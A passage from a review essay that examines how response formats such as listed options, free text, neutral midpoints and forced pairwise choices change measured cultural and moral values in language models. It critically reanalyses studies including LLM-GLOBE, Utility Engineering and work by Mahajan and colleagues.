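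Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align more strongly with a culture when their answers are unconstrained. They point out that the ordinary multiple-choice format came out best in only 13 to 33 per cent of comparisons, depending on the score and the language of the prompt. But with four formats, each would come out best a quarter of the time by chance, and counting wins ignores their size. Their partial-credit scores for English prompts, averaged over the five models, show a less clear result.

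| Persona's country | Options listed | Options reversed | Free text, stance required | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69.2 | 70.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| Bangladesh | 72.8 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 71.6 |
| United States | 58.6 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 66.8 |
| All three | 66.8 | 66.3 | 68.9 | 70.3 |

Free-text answers score 3.5 points higher overall than answers chosen from a list, but fewer of them match exactly (40 per cent against 43). With only ten questions per country, either difference amounts to about a third of a question.

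The averages hide large changes in individual models. Llama 3.3, answering as an American, went from 46.7 with options to 75.8 in free text, while GPT-4o, answering as a Bangladeshi, fell from 85.0 to 61.6. Reversing the order of the options had effects of similar size. GPT-4, answering as an American, dropped from 73.9 to 49.4. Removing the options typically changed a score by 10.3 points in either direction, and reordering them typically changed it by 8.2. A study that compares free text with a single fixed order could easily mistake the effect of option order for the effect of removing the options.

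The effect of free text does seem to vary systematically by country. It raised the American scores by 8 points, the German ones by 3 and the Bangladeshi ones not at all. On the Hofstede questions, the average correlation between a model's ranking of the six dimensions and the country's own rose from 0.35 to 0.75 for the United States, with all five models improving, and from −0.28 to about zero for Germany. It stayed at 0.38 for Bangladesh. Perhaps a model writing freely drops the persona and returns to a default close to the American profile. That would fit Wright and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 maintained a far-right persona less well in free text. Kabir and colleagues ran no prompts without a persona, so this can't be tested with their data. They also stress that only the open formats produced statistically significant Hofstede correlations, but with English prompts only three of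 sixty were significant, about as many as expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Their better argument for free text is that the scores leave out some answers. Between 5 and 7 per cent of open answers for Germany and the United States fitted no survey option, compared with none for Bangladesh. Most of these answers concerned God or abortion. In one, a model wrote that the decision to have an abortion should be left to the woman, in consultation with her doctor and loved ones. The survey question is how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, and no number on that scale expresses the view that the woman should decide. This view is a recognisable moral position, and arguably more typical of Germany than of Bangladesh.

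### What makes an open test more valid?

In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) judged the open version of their test more valid than the closed one. They based the test on GLOBE, a project that surveyed 17,370 people in 62 societies and scored each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions. In the closed version, four American and four Chinese models rated 75 statements from the GLOBE questionnaire while playing different roles in different companies. In the open version, the models made and explained 900 short decisions, such as whether to base bonuses on merit. A jury of four language models scored the explanations on the same 1 to 7 scale.

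The closed ratings varied widely between models. On performance orientation, or how much a society rewards improvement and excellence, the Chinese model GLM-4 scored 6.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 2.4. In the open version they scored 4.4 and 4.5. GLM-4 gave high numbers on nearly every dimension and GPT-3.5 gave low ones, so Karinshak and colleagues suspect that each model favours one part of the scale. The open version avoids this problem because the model never sees a scale.

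They also favour the open version because the models resembled each other more in it, as models with overlapping training data should. This is weaker evidence, because the same jury scored every model. The formula that combined the jurors' scores gave almost all the weight to GPT-4 and Claude (0.62 and 0.43, against −0.02 and 0.01 for the two Chinese jurors). If those two tend to read different texts as expressing similar values, the scored models will look similar even if they aren't.

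The remaining argument for the open version, that its results look more plausible next to the human scores, holds only for the American models. Averaged over the nine dimensions, their gap to American respondents shrank from 1.68 points in the closed version to 0.84 in the open one. The gap between the Chinese models and Chinese respondents grew slightly, from 0.82 to 0.87. On gender egalitarianism, Chinese respondents scored 3.7, while the Chinese models scored 4.2 in the closed version and 6.2 in the open one.

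Even the American improvement may be partly due to scoring. In the paper's sample item, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", but in the results, 7 is the high end of every dimension, and the researchers write that the models' numbers needed "no further steps". If the numbers were used as given, a model that strongly agreed that its company stresses order would be scored as caring little about order. The American models' closed score for humane orientation (how far a society encourages kindness and fairness) was 3.0. Reversing the scale makes it 5.0, which is close to the human 5.5. If the researchers didn't reverse such items, part of the difference between their two formats comes from a coding error.

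The two versions also differ in what their questions are about. The item "In this organization, orderliness and consistency are stressed" has the model describe an imaginary employer, while the question about bonuses asks what the model itself would do. *LLM-GLOBE* therefore compares two different tests of the same framework, and can't separate the effect of removing the options from the effect of changing the questions.

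Even if all of this were fixed and free text still came closer to the national averages, that wouldn't show that the model holds those values. Someone who has read a lot about Bangladesh can predict Bangladeshi survey answers without sharing them, and a prompt that assigns a nationality elicits the same kind of prediction. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) objects to most earlier work on the grounds that naming a nationality mixes up what a model knows about a culture with the values it represents. Without a persona, national averages are an odd standard for a different reason. A model built in China need not share the average Chinese view of gender roles, and a valid test should show when it doesn't.

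Prompting a model with a nationality doesn't reliably predict how people from that country would answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but didn't always bring them closer to those of people who live there. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) rejects the assumption that cultural alignment is a stable property of a model.

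### The same scale, with reasons first

A model can still reason before answering a closed question. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one prompt that asked for only a number and another that asked for a step-by-step justification and then the number. Both prompts ask for a point on a scale, so any change in the answers comes from the reasoning and not from removing the options.

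Libovický compared the model's answers with people's by rescaling all answers to run from 0 to 1, squaring the difference between the model's answer and the population average on each question, and averaging the results. On this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

When the models' output was sampled randomly, as is usual, reasoning before answering brought three of the four closer to the American averages but moved EuroLLM further away, from 0.059 to 0.125. When the models always took the most probable next word, two moved closer and two moved away. Reasoning roughly halved Mistral's distance with random sampling (0.041 to 0.022) and doubled it without (0.094 to 0.188). Libovický recommends combining reasoning with random sampling, which is sensible if the aim is to resemble ordinary use. But whether reasoning brings a model closer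 to the averages depends on the model and on the sampling setting, which many papers barely mention.

To help test whether a model with the right averages has anything like a person's values, Libovický also compared how answers correlate in models and in people. People's opinions on different subjects are often related. Those who want a larger role for religion, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each run through the questionnaire as one respondent, correlated every pair of answers across the runs, and measured the distance between the resulting table of correlations and the table for real respondents. Populations of different countries are 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while the models were 1.1 to 2.1 from people. Reasoning gave Mistral its best result on the averages, the 0.022, but moved its correlations further from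 people's, to a distance of 1.62, compared with 1.17 when it gave only a number.

### When the answer is a third way

Moral dilemmas add another problem, because the best answer may not be on the list. In one *LLM-GLOBE* question, for example, a professor who wants students to fill in a course evaluation can offer a bonus point either to everyone if enough students respond, or only to those who respond. The test counts the first answer as collectivist and the second as individualist.

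All four American models rewarded individuals. The Chinese model Qwen proposed giving the point to everyone if, say, 75 per cent respond, and otherwise only to those who responded. The three rules award the following points in a class of 100.

| Students who respond | Everyone or no one | Each who responds | Qwen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Qwen's rule matches the individualist option when turnout is low and the collectivist one when it is high, and no student does worse under it than under either of those options. If Qwen could reply only "group" or "individual" to the same question, it would have to drop half of its rule. It would presumably say "group", since its written answer opens by choosing the percentage. The data would then show a collectivist answer, even though Qwen's written answer avoided choosing between the two.

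Karinshak and colleagues list Qwen among the models that chose the group reward, but they also note that its answer included an alternative that was not one of the listed options. The free-text format preserved that alternative, though it could still be lost when the answer was coded.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 307 dilemmas to test how often models would take a third way if they had one. About half come from film plots and half describe situations that an AI system might face. Fifteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a group of people chose between two courses of action in one condition and among four in the other. One of the added options was a compromise that kept a central aim from each side. The other reframed the conflict, for instance by bringing in a new principle or somebody the dilemma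 had overlooked. Participants still chose from a fixed list, so the study tests the effect of adding options rather than of allowing free-text answers.

People and models chose an added option at similar overall rates, about 61 and 60 per cent, but only the models' choices depended much on who wrote the additions. People picked human-written alternatives 60.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5's 62.2 per cent, while models picked them 41.0 and 82.0 per cent of the time. Random choice among the four options would select an added one half the time, so the models slightly avoided the human-written alternatives and strongly favoured GPT-5's.

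The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues rightly don't claim that authorship caused the difference. But people's choices hardly varied between the same two sets, so something in GPT-5's writing probably led the models to choose its alternatives more often. The prompts also stressed ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict, which all favour a compromise, so the study doesn't give a general rate at which models choose a third option. Even at the lower rate, though, models chose neither original option in two out of five dilemmas, and a two-option test would have counted each of those answers as support for one side.

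The added options also changed which values the choices expressed. Another model sorted the chosen options into 16 classes of value. In the dilemmas from films, the added options raised the share of choices that expressed wisdom by 5.8 percentage points for people and 8.4 for GPT-5. Freedom fell by 0.8 points for people and 7.1 for GPT-5. In the AI dilemmas, freedom rose by 4.5 points for people and only 0.8 for GPT-5. These shifts don't show that the respondents' own values changed, because a compromise such as "consult both families first" will tend to count as wisdom, and any respondent who picks compromises will therefore look wiser.

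Choi and colleagues measured models' agreement with people only with four options on offer, so it is unclear whether the longer list raised agreement. When people chose an added option, models also chose one in 68.6 per cent of the film dilemmas and 64.7 per cent of the AI dilemmas. When people chose one of the original pair, models did so about half the time. A model that picked an added option 60 per cent of the time without reading the dilemma would agree with people in 60 per cent of the first set of cases and 40 per cent of the second. The models do about equally well in both sets relative to that baseline, although the researchers interpret the results as stronger agreement on the added options.

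### Agreeing with a principle, or ranking it

Two closed formats can also give conflicting results about morality. *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses statements and scenarios from questionnaires on moral foundations, a theory that divides morality into concerns such as care, loyalty and sanctity. In the binary test, a model earns *H* points for agreeing with a statement and 5 − *H* for disagreeing, where *H* is people's average rating of the statement on a scale from 0 to 5. In the comparative test, the model picks which of two statements is more moral and earns a point if people rated its choice higher.

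One of their pairs concerns sanctity. The first statement, that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed, averages 3.23. The second, which condemns some acts as unnatural, averages 2.15. In the binary test, a model that rejects both because it thinks only harm matters gets 1.77 + 2.85 = 4.62 points, while a model that accepts both gets 5.38, so their scores differ, as they should. In the comparative test, both models may well pick the first statement. Both then get full marks, and the model that rejects sanctity is scored as agreeing with people about it.

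Ji and colleagues added comparisons because some scenarios, such as a man secretly voting against his wife in a beauty contest, are hard to call moral or immoral. Ranking two of them may be easier, but a model can answer "which is more moral?" by guessing what most people think.

Models also give different moral reasons depending on whether they reason before or after choosing. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Models that reasoned before choosing appealed more to duties and rules, such as treating people equally, while models that chose first and explained afterwards appealed more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. The researchers repeated a question up to ten times until they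 got a valid choice, so every answer in the data names a group to save. Even if a model argues that the car should pick at random, one of the reasons the researchers catalogued, the data still record a preference for one group.

### No single direction

Didenko and colleagues, whose cultural test uses forced choices, reviewed the evidence on this format and call the direction of its effect disputed. Part of the dispute arises because the studies measured different things. By their account, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for the order and labels of the options and found that models' choices became more random. That study compared multiple choice with better-controlled multiple choice, so it doesn't show how free-text answers would differ. Didenko and colleagues cite *Break the Checkbox*, by Kabir and colleagues, as a sign that free answers inflate scores. But that paper measured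 how close models' answers were to a country's answers, and closeness can improve whether a score rises or falls. The review also cites Moore and colleagues, who measured consistency, not direction.

In a spot check for the benchmark CDEval, five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 favoured neither cultural pole, though six answers are too few to support a conclusion. Shen and colleagues tested ten models on the World Values Survey and got their most robust results from the probability a model gave to each complete answer, whereas earlier work had favoured free text. The benchmark STONIC compared how a model ranked values on a questionnaire with how it ranked them when completing situations in its own words. The median correlation was 0.04, which suggests that results from the two formats may hardly be related.

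The direction of change differs between domains too. On the Political Compass Test, removing the options turned agreement into disagreement on about a third of the propositions. *LLM-GLOBE* found that the open version raised the American models' humane orientation from 3.0 to 6.3 and lowered the Chinese models' acceptance of unequal power from 4.7 to 2.5. In the moral dilemmas, a longer list of options drew choices away from both original sides. These changes are measured in different units, so it makes little sense to compare the effect of format in politics and in morality. But because the changes go in different directions, nobody can work out what a model would have written by adjusting its multiple-choice score by a fixed amount.

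## Do forced comparisons record preferences that models do not have?

Some forced comparisons do record preferences that models do not have, mostly where the two options are close or where the model would otherwise have declined to rank them. Models answer most forced comparisons in an orderly way, but researchers disagree about how much this proves. The disagreement matters because pairwise choices can place hundreds of unrelated outcomes on a single scale, and some of the most alarming claims about models' values come from such scales, including the claim that a model values the lives of some nationalities above others.

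### From choices to a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They had 23 models (18 open and five proprietary) choose between pairs of outcomes by replying with only "A" or "B".

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, favouring pairs where the preference looked close and outcomes that had come up rarely. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and used the share of times the model chose an outcome as the probability that it prefers that outcome.

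They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome as a quantity that wobbles from one occasion to the next, and assumes that the model picks whichever outcome is worth more at that moment:

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) ÷ √(σA² + σB²)).

P(A over B) is the probability of picking A. μA and μB are the average utilities of the two outcomes, and σA and σB are their standard deviations, which measure how much each utility varies. Φ converts the result into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. The two utilities vary independently, so their variances add, and the square root of the sum is the standard deviation of the difference between them.

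Suppose A has an average utility of 1.0, B has 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by √(0.5² + 0.5²) gives about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the model should pick A 76 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations were 1.0, it should pick A only 64 per cent of the time. The result for a single pair can't show whether the averages are close or the standard deviations are large, but comparisons with many other outcomes can. A computer searches for the average and standard deviation for each of the 500 outcomes that together best reproduce all the observed shares.

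Like other scores from pairwise comparisons, the utilities can show that a model ranks a kayak above a coffee mug, but not whether it wants either.

### The case for real values

If a model had no consistent preferences, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred option in 92.0 per cent of cases, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. The largest models also showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples, whereas random choices would produce them in a quarter of triples.

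Across models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible results, as a consistent agent should under decision theory.

The utilities also stayed highly correlated when the questions were presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and its smaller version by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the request, replacing "A" and "B" with other labels, and putting the question after long stretches of unrelated programming work. They also found that a simple statistical predictor could recover the utilities from the internal activity of larger models, but hardly at all from that of small ones.

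Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. Their results rule out random answering, but they don't rule out a system that has only learned how people usually rank outcomes. Such a system would also put the asteroid last, avoid circular preferences and give much the same answers in French. It would improve with scale too, because larger models know more about what people want and make fewer mistakes with the answer format. Larger models' utilities also resemble each other more, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. This similarity fits shared knowledge of human preferences at least as well as it fits values of the models' own.

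None of the rewordings gave the model a way to avoid choosing. The biggest change of format was a set of open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. With many possible answers, that is far better than chance, so the utilities aren't purely a product of the two-option prompt, although the model still had to pick one painting.

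Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choice can record indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging the answers across both orders turns this habit into an even split. The researchers interpret the habit as a learned way of expressing indifference, because the averaged data fit the utilities much better. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the habit, so the result supports averaging more than it supports their explanation of the habit.

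An even split can also mean either that the options are equally good or that they can't be compared. An extra $100 will settle the choice for someone who is indifferent between two jobs, but not for someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law. The theory behind utility scales allows indifference but requires every pair to be comparable, and a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" makes every pair look comparable.

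### The price of a life

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* concern what the researchers call exchange rates. They had GPT-4o compare different numbers of lives from different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where *N* is the number of lives, *a* is how fast utility rises as the number grows, and *b* is the utility of one life. They then calculated how many lives from one country have the same utility as one life from another. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

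That number need not reflect a strong preference. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*, so a rate of ten requires a difference of 2.3 × *a*. With invented values of 0.1 for *a* and 0.5 for every standard deviation, the difference is 0.23, and the model picks the Japanese life over the American one 63 per cent of the time. With *a* at 1.0, the same exchange rate would mean picking it 99.9 per cent of the time. A high exchange rate can therefore come from a weak preference in a model that barely responds to the number of lives. The rates also depend on the task around the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that they shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

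*Randomness, Not Representation* reran the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using the same eleven countries and temperature, to test whether the result depended on the lack of a neutral option. The rerun had two versions.

| | Original study | Rerun without a midpoint | Rerun with a midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model compares | Varying numbers of lives | One person from each country | One person from each country |
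| Answers allowed | A or B | Strongly or somewhat prefer A or B | The same four, plus "No preference" |
| Score | Exchange rate from fitted curves | Average rating from 0 to 1 | Average rating from 0 to 1 |
| Result | Countries valued unequally | Countries valued unequally | 0.50 for every country |

The researchers asked about each of the 55 possible pairs of eleven countries in both orders and three times over. When the midpoint, "No preference", was available, GPT-4o chose it every time.

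The original study and the rerun differ in several ways, so the rerun can't show what the exchange rates would have been with a neutral option. But the rerun's own two versions differ only in the midpoint, and their results are completely different. GPT-4o also doesn't seem to favor midpoints in general. In another experiment, the researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o, to compare job applicants' cover letters on a five-point scale that also had "No preference" in the middle, and the ratings were spread widely across the scale.

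That experiment suggests that the act of comparing can bring out differences. The letters came in pairs with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models' ratings clustered more tightly around neutral when they rated each letter separately than when they compared the two side by side. The average preference differed significantly between the methods on three of the six cultural dimensions. Both methods offered a neutral answer, so the lack of one can't explain these results.

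The researchers conclude that answers like GPT-4o's are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. The two groups broadly agree that GPT-4o treats lives as equal when the question allows it and ranks them when forced to choose, but they disagree about which answer reflects its preferences.

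Asking in both orders cancels out a habit of picking the first option, and two different scoring methods both found inequality, so something else tilts the forced answers. But that tilt need not be a preference. People who have to name a random number also favour some numbers, and nobody infers that they value those numbers more. "No preference" between two strangers' lives is also a moral position that many people would defend, and a model with that position has no accurate answer to choose on the four-point scale.

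### When an option gets slightly better

A ranking can also be internally inconsistent. *Incoherent Values?* took statements from the 500 outcomes and wrote better and worse versions of each, forming seven-step "ladders" with the original statement in the middle. An example in the researchers' instructions goes from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Another model checked that the steps went from worse to better, and 100 ladders remained after this audit.

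The researchers compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking 20 times per pair, half in each order. Suppose one of the fixed statements is about receiving a kayak. If a model prefers the generator to the kayak, it should also prefer a better generator to the kayak. More generally, the share of times it picks the generator should never fall as the generator improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

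Here p₁ is the share for the worst version and p₇ the share for the best. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step curves never fell. The figure ranged from 10.1 per cent for a base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could tell which generator was better, but they didn't reliably choose better generators more often when the alternative was something else.

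This result conflicts less than it seems to with the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported. A curve passes only if all six steps from one version to the next hold up, so a model can fail on many curves even when most single steps hold up. If each step independently had a 92 per cent chance of holding up, only 0.92⁶, or about 61 per cent, of curves would pass. The curves also mostly rose, as the best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93 per cent of the variation on average.

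The pass rate is also an imperfect way to rank models, because a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1 per cent of them passed, but only 58.0 per cent showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. A flat curve isn't a mistake if the fixed statement is far better or far worse than every step, but it passes easily. Passing was harder for the base model, because the researchers scored it from its probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a minute dip counted as a failure. Its curves still followed a rising pattern as closely as almost any other model's.

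Even so, the ladders reveal a weakness in the earlier evidence. Triples drawn at random from 500 very different outcomes will mostly contain large differences in value, and a model doesn't need finely ordered preferences to rank an asteroid, a coffee mug and $5,000. Ladders test small differences, which claims about exchange rates often depend on. The low rate of circles among random triples is only weak evidence that models rank outcomes of similar value consistently.

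The ladders also don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed on 25.3 per cent of curves, the middle one on 54.1 and the largest on 41.3. Reasoning before answering raised these to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. The researchers infer that reasoning matters more than size, which holds within the GPT-5.4 family. But reasoning added only about 2 points for Nemotron and 4 for Opus, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7.

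They also suggest that models are least coherent where their training texts disagree, as on religion and personal freedom. This is little more than a guess, because the religion category contains one ladder and the personal freedom category contains three. Every question in the study was a forced choice, so the results can't show how many dips came from pairs on which the model would have preferred not to choose.

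### Allowing neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues measured how often models would rather not choose. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that earlier researchers had drawn from the principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, they asked 24 models which of two values should take priority in a conflict. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model takes a role, such as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, and has two possible actions. Another model had labelled the values behind each action.

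When "Equal Preference" and "Depends" were offered as answers, models chose one of them in 48.2 to 100 per cent of the questions about stated preferences, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly took sides, while variants of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers almost every time.

The researchers then ranked the values for each model and calculated Spearman's ρ between the stated and revealed rankings. They did this in three ways.

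| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a value's two ranks typically differ by almost six places when ρ is 0.2 and by about three and a half when ρ is 0.7. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that Llama 3.1 405B doesn't act on the values it states, while the second row alone would suggest that it largely does.

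Even the link with capability depends on the format. Among the 16 models with a score on an index of general capability, more capable models had a higher ρ in the second arrangement (correlation 0.58, p = 0.02), but capability and ρ were not significantly related in the other two. The evidence for a link is modest, since only one of the three results was significant and the sample was only 16 models.

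### What happens to the discarded answers

In all three arrangements, the rankings use only answers that pick a side. For example, suppose a model comparing values A and B answers "depends" 70 per cent of the time, A 20 per cent and B 10 per cent. A then wins 20 of every 30 decisive answers, or 67 per cent, although the model chose it only 20 per cent of the time.

Now take away "depends". If the decisive answers stay as they were, A's share is

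20 + 70 × *s*,

where *s* is the fraction of the former "depends" answers that go to A.

| How the 70 per cent splits | A's forced share | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Two to one for A, like the decisive answers | 67% | A |
| Evenly | 55% | A |
| 40 to 60 against A | 48% | B |

The first row is the only case in which discarding neutral answers and forcing a choice give the same result. In the last row, B wins the forced comparison although the model chose A twice as often when it was free to choose neither. B wins whenever *s* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so even a mild habit, such as leaning towards a more familiar word, could reverse the result. Counting every neutral answer as half a win for each side would give A 55 per cent, the same as if the forced choices had split those answers evenly.

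GPT-4o's answers about nationality are the extreme case. It gave no decisive answers when the midpoint was available, so the ranking on the four-point scale is based entirely on answers that would otherwise have been neutral.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the figures from Mahajan and colleagues. When they force stated preferences, every comparison that the model would have left open still counts as a win for one value. If those wins are close to arbitrary, they add noise to the ranking and lower its correlation with other measures. Leaving them out reduces that noise, and ρ rises.

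But discarding answers also changes what the ranking measures. A model might take a side on privacy only when the alternative is creativity or adaptability, and choose privacy every time. The same model might take a side on truthfulness only when the alternative is protection, and choose truthfulness half the time. Privacy would then rank above truthfulness even if the model had never chosen between the two.

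There can also be very few remaining answers. The researchers asked about each of the 240 ordered pairs of 16 values in five wordings, for 1,200 questions. They excluded models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time. A model just under that limit would have its values ranked on about 12 answers, or on about 30 for the 3,000 dilemmas.

That probably explains much of the collapse in the last arrangement. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items will have a ρ below −0.2 about a fifth of the time by chance, so a badly measured ranking would produce scattered negative values. The dilemmas in which a model still takes a side are also unrepresentative, presumably because they are more one-sided. A ρ near zero therefore doesn't show that models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case and recommend modelling neutral answers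 instead of discarding them.

Question wording may also have contributed to the rise to 0.7. The forced baseline follows an earlier protocol, whose questions included which value is "more important to uphold", while the new questions ask which value should take priority in a conflict. If the baseline kept the old wording, some of the improvement may come from the new wording being closer to the choice a model faces in a dilemma.

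The researchers also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to always follow the higher-ranked value. This raised ρ slightly for a few small models, but often lowered it, and did so consistently for the Claude models. If the ranking had captured how a model weighs values in practice, including it in the instructions should not have lowered ρ. However, each action could involve several values, and the model may have identified different ones than the labelling model did.

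### Undecided, or unwilling to say?

A model may give a neutral answer because it has no settled preference, in which case a forced choice records a preference it does not have. But the model may also lean one way and stay neutral because it was trained not to say so, and a forced choice then reveals which way it leans.

The rise in ρ is the best evidence for the first reading. If neutral answers hid leanings that also guided the models' choices in dilemmas, forcing the models to choose should have made the stated ranking match the revealed one more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the match was much better when neutral answers were left out. The position habits that Mazeika and colleagues found also support this reading, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose a particular letter when they had no clear preference among the outcomes.

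"It depends" is also often the right answer. Whether privacy should come before truthfulness depends on whose privacy it is and what the lie would be. A thoughtful person might refuse to rank the two in general but have firm views on every particular case, and a model that does the same is not withholding a general preference.

That excuse is weaker in the dilemmas, which supply the details. The rate of neutral answers depended heavily on the model family, whereas most models should have been neutral if the dilemmas were undecidable. This suggests trained habits or an attraction to certain options, which the study can't separate because the neutral options always came last. Training can change how often a model declines. GPT-3.5 almost stopped declining political statements after Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned it to be liberal or conservative. But the fine-tuning also gave it new leanings,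 so the result doesn't show whether the original model already had hidden ones.

The strongest evidence of a hidden leaning is the tilt in GPT-4o's answers about nationality, which recurs under different methods. The tilt could still be just an association with country names that affects the answer only when nothing else does. Such a leaning may matter when a system has to choose, but whether forced choices predict how models behave in use is a separate question.

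The two readings lead to different predictions about the pairs that a model leaves open. If the model is undecided, its forced answers on those pairs should change with the wording and fail to predict its choices in dilemmas. If it is reticent, the answers should stay the same under rewording and predict those choices. Mazeika and colleagues tested rewording but did not identify the open pairs. Mahajan and colleagues identified the open pairs but reported no separate test of the forced answers to them.

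## Why does the response format change the answer?

Replacing a forced choice with an essay changes at least five things at once. The model can stay neutral, it isn't pressed to pick a side, and it has room to reason before it commits. It is also writing for a reader instead of stating a view, and someone has to interpret the essay, whereas an answer of "A" or "B" needs little interpretation. Any of these changes could affect the result by itself, so a study that compares only these two formats can't show which change was responsible. Some experiments come close to changing one thing at a time, though most do so within multiple choice.

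### Somewhere to put a neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* has the clearest test so far of how a neutral option changes a model's answers. In that test, GPT-4o stopped ranking people by country once the scale had a midpoint.

Neutral options don't all mean the same thing. "No preference" and "depends" are views about the question, while "prefer not to answer" avoids it. When Mahajan and colleagues offered both "Equal Preference" and "Depends", Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70 per cent of cases, while Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "Depends". Wachter and colleagues argue that a middle category can't replace an option to decline. They cite research on people in which a midpoint made answers more valid on topics where many respondents were neutral, but less valid on polarising topics, which most political tests ask about.

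In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of letting models decline to answer. They used questions about gender that give no basis for an answer, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach maths, with no other information about either. Ten open-weight models answered with two options, and again with a third, "Prefer not to answer". The researchers measured the gap between the shares of choices that went to each side, so 0 points means an even split and 100 means every choice went to one side. When the third option was available, they calculated the gap only from answers that chose a side.

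| What the model had to judge (data set) | Median share of "prefer not to answer" | Models whose gap moved by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Which association is more unusual (StereoSet) | 3% | 1 of 10 |
| The same, with material from Reddit (RedditBias) | 18% | 4 of 10 |
| Who is likelier to have made a toxic statement (DecodingTrust) | 25% | 3 of 10 |
| Who should get an advantage (DiscrimEvalGen) | 93% | 6 of 10 |
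| Who fits a description, without evidence (BBQ) | 98% | 9 of 10 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option has only a marginal effect on preferences and rarely moves the gap by more than five points. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which it moved the gap that far in 23 of 50 cases. Most of those cases come from the two data sets in which the models usually declined to choose. On BBQ, all nine of the large moves were towards an even split. Models hardly ever used the neutral option on StereoSet, so it couldn't change the results much, and the steady results there don't show what happens when a model would rather not choose. Where models decline 98 per cent of the time, the gap describes only the remaining 2 per cent of responses.

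### Being told to choose

A strict instruction about answer format can make a model refuse less often, even when the prompt lists refusal as an option. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six Llama 2 and Mistral models 414 survey questions on public issues. They kept the same options, including "Refused", but varied how strict the instruction was. The loosest version told the model to select one of the listed options, a stricter one to "only give a single letter", and another to start its answer with a letter. Five of the six models refused most often under the loosest instruction.

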